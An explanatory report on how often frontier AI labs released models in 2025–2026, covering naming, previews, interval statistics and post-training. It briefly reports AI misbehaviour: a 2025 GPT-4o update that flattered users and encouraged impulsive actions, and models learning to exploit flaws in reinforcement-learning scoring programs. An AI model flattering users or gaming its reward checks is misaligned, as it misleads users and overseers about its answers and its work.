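# Faster releases, point versions and changing leads among frontier AI labs, 2025–2026

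## What counts as a model release

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and other data and can write, answer questions, produce code and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Companies offer these models to the public in chat applications such as ChatGPT, and to software developers through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to a model. A frontier lab is a company whose best models are at or near the top of general capability rankings. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

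For several years, frontier AI labs released new flagship models only occasionally. In 2025 and 2026 they moved to frequent point versions, where the number after the decimal point changes, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and the top-ranked model on public rankings began to change every few weeks. The size of this shift depends partly on what counts as a release, because labs, journalists and users apply the word to several different events in a model's life cycle.

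### From pretraining to a product

Training starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The training software compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the prediction. The result is the base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet a dependable assistant. A lab can make several released versions from one base model.

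Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored on several reward signals, and the model is updated to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, so two models from the same base can differ considerably.

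Some labs divide the work a little differently. Before fine-tuning Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI (the name xAI's website now uses) did a supplemental training run on curated engineering data and text generated by other models, according to *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). The company then used the previous version, Grok 4.5, to produce new fine-tuning examples, filtered out the faulty ones, and went on to reinforcement learning.

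A lab saves the state of a model at intervals during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Outside testers often receive an earlier checkpoint than the public does, which limits what their results show about the released model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, the evaluation group METR had both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails.

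A lab then has to decide which candidate to ship. OpenAI said in 2025 that its staff test many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and evaluate it. Automated test sets measure mathematics, coding and chat performance, and experienced employees spend time talking to the model, which the company internally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of ordinary users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the existing model. Some members of the public therefore use a new model before it has a release date.

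A lab releases a checkpoint together with standing instructions, limits on use, software that screens requests and answers, and settings for how long the model reasons before it replies. In GPT-5.6, for example, a classifier can pause an answer on a risky subject while a larger model reviews the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A lab can also release the same trained model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable share one underlying model. Mythos goes to trusted organizations that do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work, while Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the general public.

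Labs usually publish a system card with a major model, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-5.6 covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), factual errors, accidental deletion of data, deceptive behavior, and the risk that the model could help with biological or computer attacks. It also includes results from outside testers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card in *GPT-5.6* and found it thinner than Anthropic's cards, particularly on alignment, meaning whether a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. He also complained that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, so readers often cannot tell whether a score is good. Small updates may come without a card, since OpenAI's 2025 account mentions system cards only for big new launches.

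### Product lines, tiers and model names

Most labs sell several models at once, in tiers that differ in size and price. Anthropic's current range runs from Haiku, for simple high-volume work, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. Input prices range from $0.10 per million tokens (the word fragments labs use to measure text) for Haiku 5.5 to $8 for Fable 5.2. The line-ups in the table come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the model pages that Google and xAI maintained in fall 2026.

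| Lab | Product line | Tiers of the general-purpose models, most capable first | Examples from fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, available in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API | Astra, Sol, Terra, Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude | Fable (Mythos for approved organizations), Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
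| Google | Gemini | Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite in the Gemini 3 series; Argon in Gemini 4 | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| xAI | Grok | One general model with adjustable reasoning | Grok 4.7 |

A lab can update its model tiers at different times. When OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna with GPT-5.6, it said the number would identify the generation and each tier could advance at its own pace. By November 2026, its current models had three different numbers, as the table shows. GPT-6 also had no single release date. Astra came out on September 3, and Sol and Luna followed on September 22.

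Claims that one of these models is the strongest are usually based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions, and on rankings, which order models by score or by users' preferences. A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. In August 2026, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined nine benchmarks.

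Developers need a more exact model name than the one used in advertising. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The two can look identical, and the labs' naming conventions conflict. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot whose weights and configuration the company will not update, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. At xAI, a plain model name is an alias for the latest stable version, and only a name with a date stays fixed. xAI recommends aliases to most users so that they get new features automatically, while Google advises most developers of finished applications to choose a specific stable model.

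OpenAI uses aliases in both its numbered and unnumbered lines. A request for gpt-5.6 goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a request for chat-latest goes to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated chat-latest on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time giving developers who used it a different model under the same name.

### Announcement, preview, general availability and silent change

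The public often first hears of a model through an announcement, which may come before the model is finished. On November 10, 2026, xAI's head, Elon Musk, said that Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He had reportedly described the model's size as early as September. According to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), there was still no official launch date, price, model name for developers or benchmark result on December 6, and a rumor about December 9 rested on one person's reading of a pale figure 9 in a teaser image. A model at this stage should not count as released, even after about three months in the news.

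GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. OpenAI published its benchmark results, prices and system card on June 26, 2026, but at the US government's request, only a small group of trusted partners could use it. General access followed on July 9 through the API, ChatGPT and Codex, though Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) warned that the models might take 24 hours to reach everyone. The choice between the two main dates moves the release by 13 days, a large difference for a lab that releases often. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out 69 days after the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 days after its general release.

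A "preview" can also be much closer to a normal launch. Developers can pay for Google's preview models and may use them in finished products, usually with tighter request limits, but Google can withdraw a preview with as little as two weeks' warning. It has already shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and in the fall of 2026 it still offered Gemini 3.1 Pro under a preview name. Counting only the models Google has declared stable would leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, while counting every preview as a release would treat Google's open previews the same as OpenAI's closed one.

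Access limited to selected users is sometimes permanent. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, with no way to sign up. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, became available on June 9, 2026, to approved customers of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available the same day. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, June 9 can count as a general release of that model or as a restricted release of Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards.

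General availability means that ordinary customers can use a model without special approval, though not necessarily in every product. OpenAI labeled GPT-6.1 Terra generally available on October 26, 2026, but offered it in the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT and not in ordinary chat, according to OpenAI's *Release Notes*. API and chat releases can also be weeks apart. Developers got GPT-4.1 through the API in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give May 14 as the start of its rollout to paying ChatGPT users.

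Release dates are hardest to assign when a lab changes a model already in use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, without changing its name, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not proactively announced it, and by its own account the release notes gave too little information. The company initially attributed the problem to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these adjustments rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. On April 28, OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, also called GPT-4o, and it promised to communicate even subtle updates in future.

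A lab can change a model's behavior without retraining it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also mistakenly shortened reasoning at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. OpenAI corrected the error on February 4, and its entry about the fix also recorded the January change. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, but warns that updates to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and request routing, occasionally cause minor differences in what users see.

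### The rhythm before 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4, which the public regarded as its next flagship, almost three years later in March 2023. Anthropic released its first public Claude the same month. The Claude 3 generation, the first in three tiers, followed a year later, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*.

These long gaps between flagships make labs look less active than they were, because labs were also replacing models under unchanged names. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), reproduced documentation in which the alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from June 13, 2023, and was due to switch to a newer one on December 11. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year made five major updates to its personality and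 helpfulness, none of which received a new version number. Some of the increase in releases since then may therefore come from labs numbering updates that they would once have shipped under the old name.

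## How often the labs release, and how the interval is measured

A release interval is the number of days between two successive releases. Calculating one requires deciding which models count, which date to use for each, and whether to pool several labs. Published averages for 2025 range from about 4 to 55 days, largely because people made those decisions differently.

### Main releases since January 2025

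Most dates in the table below come from OpenAI's and Google's changelogs, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026). SpaceXSI is the name on xAI's developer documentation. The research group Epoch AI supplies the dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 Beta.

Each date is the first day ordinary customers could use the model in at least one product, as far as these records show. Google's open previews therefore count, but OpenAI's closed preview of GPT-5.6 does not. Gemini 2.0 Flash is missing because Google opened its preview in December 2024, before the table begins. Models that one lab launched on the same day count as one release.

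The table leaves out image, voice and video models, "pro" versions that give an existing model more computing time, and models sold as mini, nano or Lite. It includes o3-mini because OpenAI released it before the full o3, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because it was the first model numbered 5.3.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | o3-mini (Jan 31), GPT-4.5 (Feb 27) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5, preview), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25, preview) | |
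| Apr–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 and o4-mini (Apr 16) | Opus 4 (May 22) | 2.5 Flash (Apr 17, preview) | Grok 3 (Apr 3, API) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29) | | Grok 4 (Jul 9) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Haiku 4.5 (Oct 15), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | 3 Pro (Nov 18, preview), 3 Flash (Dec 17, preview) | Grok 4.1 (Nov 17) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17) | 3.1 Pro (Feb 19, preview) | Grok 4.20 (Mar 10, API) |
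| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Sonnet 5 (Jun 30) | 3.5 Flash (May 19) | Grok 4.3 Beta (Apr 17) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Sep 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 29) | Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sep 28) | 3.6 Flash (Jul 21), 3.7 Flash (Aug 13), 3.8 Flash (Sep 2) | Grok 4.5 (Jul 8), Grok 4.6 (Aug 12), Grok 4.7 (Sep 21) |
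| Oct 1–Dec 5, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra (Oct 26), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Haiku 5.5 (Oct 7), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13), Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen (all by Dec 3) | |

The table gives only a latest possible release date for the newest Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Neon in use in one of Google's security tools on November 23. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of software notices, lists Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as available by December 3.

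Counting by these rules, the four labs made 19 releases between January 1 and December 5, 2025, and 35 in the same period of 2026. OpenAI went from 6 to 9, Anthropic from 6 to 12, Google from 4 to 9 and xAI from 3 to 5.

Different rules would change many of the entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available as a free experimental model on March 25, 2025, and as a paid preview on April 4. Google replaced the preview on May 6 and again on June 5, then declared a stable version on June 17. That could count as one release or five, and the possible dates span 84 days. OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex in its coding products on February 5, 2026, but not through the API until February 24. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, three days after launch, and began to restore it on July 1. Counting from the restoration would lengthen the interval between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from 12 days to 34.

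A company's own use of the word "release" is little help in deciding what to count. The items OpenAI listed as releases between June and October 2026 included new voice models and an offer of free access for 100,000 academic researchers.

### Mean, median and trailing rate

The mean interval for a series of releases is:

mean interval = (days from the first release to the last) ÷ (number of releases − 1)

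The mean interval between releases is the time from the first to the last, divided by one less than the number of releases. Claude Opus is a convenient example because Anthropic kept the same tier name throughout. It released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, 488 days later, with six versions in between (4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). These eight releases have seven gaps between them, so the mean interval is 488 ÷ 7, or just under 70 days, rather than the 61 days that dividing by eight would give.

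The gaps were 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. The median, or middle value when they are sorted, is 70. The mean is about the same here, but the two can differ widely when a lab alternates long waits with bursts of launches. The mean depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases, so it would have been the same if Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a month earlier.

The trailing twelve-month rate shows whether the pace is changing, which neither of those numbers does. It counts the releases in the 365 days up to a chosen date and can be recalculated for any later date. For Opus, the rate was two a year on September 22, 2025, and six a year on September 22, 2026. The rate reacts slowly, though, because a burst of launches stays in the total for a full year after the lab has stopped.

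All of these measures also handle the current, unfinished gap poorly. By December 5, 2026, Anthropic had gone 74 days since Opus 5.5 without a new Opus, already longer than any gap since Opus 4.5. A mean of completed gaps leaves out those 74 days and makes Opus releases look more frequent than they currently are.

### How much came from extra tiers

A lab can raise its total number of releases by updating each model more often or by selling more kinds of model, and Anthropic did both. The average gap between Opus releases fell from 93 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 to 60 days over the five gaps between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Customers who used only Opus therefore got new versions more often, though the 93-day average is based on just two gaps, one of them the 111-day wait for Opus 4.5.

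Anthropic added the Fable tier in June 2026. Counting Opus and Fable together, it made nine releases from Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, to Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The gaps between them were 73, 70, 42, 12, 45, 39, 21 and 48 days, a total of 350 and a mean of about 44.

The mean interval fell from 93 days to 60 within the Opus line, and from 60 to 44 when Fable is included. About two thirds of the total drop came from shorter intervals between Opus releases and one third from adding Fable. The exact split depends on the starting period, but both parts are substantial. If Sonnet and Haiku are also included, there have been 13 releases since Opus 4.5, with a mean interval of 29 days.

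Someone who always wants the strongest Claude on general sale, however, would have moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 after only 12 days, then waited 84 days for Fable 5.1 and 69 for Fable 5.2. Those two waits are about as long as the gaps between Opus versions at the start of 2026. Anthropic's top model has changed more often than it did in 2025, but most of that increase in frequency came before the summer.

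OpenAI's flagship releases have sped up much less. From GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, to GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the gaps between its numbered flagships were 98, 28, 84, 49, 77 and 56 days, with a mean of 65 and a median of 66.5. The first three gaps average 70 days and the last three 61, a small difference given that individual gaps ranged from 28 to 98 days. The overall mean also depends on which models are counted, and including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex would lower it by nine days, to 56.

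Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Between GPT-5.5 in April and Astra, OpenAI made one main release, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

OpenAI then made three more releases in 53 days, an average of one every 18 days. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came 19 days after Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra 27 days after that. All of these models are in cheaper tiers than Astra. The company described GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price.

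Astra's successor took longer, between 64 and 88 days. The range is wide because OpenAI's changelog had no entry for GPT-6.2 up to November 5, and the model was out before the end of the month. With GPT-6.2 Astra included, the mean interval between flagships since GPT-5 is 65 to 69 days, depending on the November date used. The mean for all 12 main releases over the same period is 41 to 44 days. Nearly all of that difference comes from the additional models, and the flagship line contributed very little to OpenAI's recent speed-up.

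Google's Pro line shows no steady acceleration. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 48 days after 2.0 Pro, but Google then took 238 days to release 3 Pro, 93 to release 3.1 Pro and 236 to release Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model at the time. The wait is even longer if previews are excluded. After making Gemini 2.5 Pro stable in June 2025, Google took 483 days to make another model at the top of its range, Argon, generally available to developers.

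Releases of Flash, Google's faster and cheaper tier, sped up more than those of any other line in the table. The gaps between Gemini 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were 153, 63, 23 and 20 days. A count limited to Google's largest models would not show this acceleration, even though most of Google's new releases in the summer of 2026 were Flash models.

xAI sells one general model, so added tiers cannot explain its figures. The gaps from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7 were 131, 113, 38, 82, 35 and 40 days, and the average fell from 94 days for the first three to 52 for the last three. But xAI released nothing on this list between September 21 and December 5, 2026. At 75 days, that unfinished gap is about twice as long as either of the two before it.

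### Releases in clusters

The releases were unevenly spread, with all four labs launching a main model between November 17 and December 11, 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 first, on November 17. According to The Day After AI's *Grok 4.1 Launch* (2025), the model took first place on one public ranking and then lost it to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on November 18. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI had also introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding version of GPT-5.1, on November 19.

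A tighter cluster came in early September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) added Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and counted four models in 72 hours. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting with a limited set of organizations and would open Astra to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days". But OpenAI's changelog dates the API release September 3, and the table uses that date.

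Less than three weeks later, Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, followed by GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29.

Clusters like these strongly affect the median when labs are pooled. The four labs released main models on seven different days in September 2026, and the gaps between those days were 1, 1, 18, 1, 6 and 1. The mean gap is 4.7 days and the median is 1 day. A writer could cite that median to claim that a new model comes out every day, although there were no releases between September 4 and September 20.

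The table has 30 releases between February 5 and October 26, 2026. In nine cases, the next release came on the same day or the day after. If the labs had picked weekdays at random, there would be about five such cases on average, and nine or more roughly one time in ten. The releases are therefore somewhat closer together than chance would suggest, but this is weak evidence that the labs were timing their launches against one another.

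### Why published counts disagree

Several writers have tried to measure the overall pace of releases. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) reported the figures from a chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases that spread widely on X on September 22, 2026. The article's Chinese title gives an average of one new flagship every six days. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) looked at five labs separately. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report that nobody at the company checked, used a public list of 223 models from ten labs.

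| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagships from seven labs, pooled | Mean gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 8 in 2026 to mid-July |
| Chart reported by 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic, pooled | One release every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 in 2026 |
| SwiftAlerts | Five labs separately, without minor point releases | Trailing rate in mid-2026: Anthropic 6 a year, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2, Meta 0 |
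| Keenable, wide count | All listed public language models from ten labs, pooled | One release every 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025 |
| Keenable, narrow count | Only models that took the lead on one benchmark index | Average of the last five gaps: 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026 |

Most of the difference between these numbers comes from pooling, or counting several labs' releases together. If seven labs each release a model every 56 days, together they release one every 8 days on average. This combined interval shrinks whenever another lab starts releasing models, even if the existing labs don't speed up. Segreto points this out and also gives separate averages for individual labs. Anthropic's mean gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35.

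The table of releases suggests what Segreto probably counted. Anthropic's six releases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 have a mean gap of 55 days, and its six from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 have a mean gap of 29. Both match Segreto's figures exactly, but only if the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models count as "flagship" releases. Segreto's figure of 52 days for OpenAI in 2025 can be reproduced in the same way if GPT-4.1 and o3, released two days apart, count separately. For 2026, Segreto gives OpenAI 35 days, but GPT-5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 alone have a mean gap of 51, so Segreto must have included at least one lesser launch.

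The chart of OpenAI and Anthropic combines releases from only two labs, so its 18-day interval corresponds to about 36 days for each lab. 新智元 separately counted 14 flagships in the 265 days from the start of 2026 to September 22, and divided the whole period by the number of releases to get 19 days. If the first of the 14 came on February 5, dividing the 229 days from then to September 22 by the 13 gaps between releases gives just under 18. The six-day figure in the headline also includes at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese companies.

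新智元 also reports that Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, then lists the release dates of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, so the 26-day average must include models from other tiers.

SwiftAlerts aimed to be stricter, to avoid rewarding labs for inflating their version numbers. It excluded "point releases and minor checkpoints" but kept major updates. Its examples include GPT-5.5 and the Claude series up to Opus 4.8, so the distinction leaves a good deal to judgment. SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. Of those last three, only Google is in the release table. SwiftAlerts did not chart xAI.

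The assessment of Google was also soon out of date. SwiftAlerts had already noticed a late burst of releases when it published its chart on June 20, 2026. Google then released three Flash models in just over six weeks, and four Gemini 4 models by early December. Whether Google is an accelerating lab now depends on whether Flash counts as a frontier model.

### Which claims of acceleration hold

All these counts show releases coming much faster in 2026 than at the start of each series, whether that was 2023 or the end of 2024. This holds whether the count pools releases, averages OpenAI and Anthropic separately, or, like Keenable's, includes only models that took a benchmark lead.

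Anthropic's acceleration since 2025 is just as robust. It appears in the Opus line alone, in Opus and Fable together, across all tiers, and in the separate figures from Segreto and SwiftAlerts. The evidence that OpenAI has sped up since 2024 is solid, but its further speed-up since GPT-5 depends mainly on counting the models below the flagship. Google has clearly accelerated its Flash releases but not its Pro releases. xAI's intervals shortened through September 2026, but that pattern did not continue.

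There is much less support for the idea that the interval keeps halving every year. Keenable's wide count rose from 21 models in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, but the first seven months of 2026 were on course for only about 94. In its narrow count, the average gap between benchmark leaders nearly doubled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. (How much better each new model was is a separate matter.)

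Predictions of daily releases depend on that halving continuing. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the OpenAI and Anthropic chart and forecast a new model every day by early 2027. Segreto's own extrapolation has the industry as a whole reaching that pace around 2029 or 2030, Anthropic around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033, and Segreto is skeptical even of that. Part of the recent speedup came from labs no longer saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

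The pace of releases in the fall of 2026 does little to support the faster forecast. The four labs made 14 main releases from July through September, about one every six and a half days, and eight from October 1 to December 5, about one every eight days.

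## How a new version can be ready within weeks

Pretraining a large model takes months, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only a week after GPT-6 Sol. Labs can release this often because they build several versions from one base model and work on several versions at once. For example, a lab that starts a six-month project every two months will release a model every two months once the first is finished, even though each one takes six months.

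### From base model to release

A lab making a point version can start with a base model it already has. It may continue pretraining for a while on selected data, as SpaceXAI did with engineering data for Grok 4.6. Most of the new work is then post-training, and in recent models much of that is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Engineers set up an environment with tasks, tools the model may use, and a program that scores the result. In a coding environment, for example, the model edits software and the scoring program runs tests on it. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training reinforces the successful ones. A lab can improve the model at spreadsheets or security research by adding environments, without pretraining it again.

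Reinforcement learning also produces usable models before training ends. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and finish some tasks, so the lab can test any checkpoint and ship it if the results are good enough. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is much less useful, because it predicts text worse than the finished base model will and still needs post-training.

But later checkpoints are not always better. A model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring program, or get worse at things the new tasks don't cover. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice in the spring of 2025, and Epoch AI scored all three versions on its composite Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The March version scored 144.6, the May version 143.0 and the June version 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so the dip in May may be noise, but the two updates together raised the score by only 1.2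 points.

A lab can make cheaper tiers through distillation, in which a large model answers many prompts and a small model is trained to imitate those answers. This usually costs far less than having the small model learn the same skills by trial and error. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after the larger GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove it.

The lab then picks a checkpoint, adjusts the safety classifiers around it and reduces the cost of running it. It can store the weights at lower numerical precision, for example, or train the model to reason more briefly. These changes can alter the model's answers, so the lab has to repeat at least some of its tests.

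Labs rarely publish how long each step takes, but a few dates allow rough estimates. Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026, according to 新智元, and released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. If Argon came from that run, it took between 74 and 104 days from the start of pretraining to release. Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning by November 10 and still had no launch date on December 6, so reinforcement learning and the steps after it can take at least 26 days.

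### New base models and reused ones

OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations if it had continued that pattern.

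According to Epoch AI, most labs until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to improve reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million. The saving varies with the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data.

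OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. But a large model is slower and more expensive to run in training environments, and each round of experiments takes longer. Good training tasks also take time to design. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The resulting model, GPT-5, was much stronger than the larger GPT-4.5, scoring 150.0 on the ECI against 137.6. Even o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 141.5.

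These estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

Epoch AI did not expect the savings to last. By one estimate it cites, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it from there would double the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but its compute figure has not been published, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast.

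The evidence on other releases is thinner. Gemini 4 had a new pretraining run, which Google described as its most ambitious so far. The supplemental training for Grok 4.6 suggests that SpaceXAI reused an existing base model, probably Grok 4.5's. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that an unusually large training run explains Claude Mythos's jump in performance. That would point to a new base model, but Todd inferred the amount of compute from the model's performance.

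For most of the other point versions, including GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.1 to 5.5, it is unclear which share a base model. The gaps between them are often too short for a lab to pretrain, post-train and test a large model from scratch, but some could still have new base models, because a lab can pretrain one while it is still releasing versions of the last. The compute estimate for GPT-5 also doesn't show whether OpenAI pretrained its smaller model specially or used one it already had.

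### How much of the work AI does

Labs also use their existing models to build new ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had been instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions to debug the training run, manage deployment and analyze test results. OpenAI did not show how much sooner this made the model ready.

By September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as its human researchers, according to 新智元. An agent may produce much less in a day than a person, or more, so this measures activity rather than progress. OpenAI cautioned that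 research has many potential bottlenecks and that its overall pace probably won't rise as fast as such numbers.

Anthropic has published more figures, the best known of which is the share of its code that Claude writes. In a securities filing in October 2026, it said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both numbers measure the volume of code, not its difficulty or value. The share may also depend on how Anthropic counts. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower figure than The Decoder, which reported over 90%, though both appear to have been covering the same Anthropic paper.

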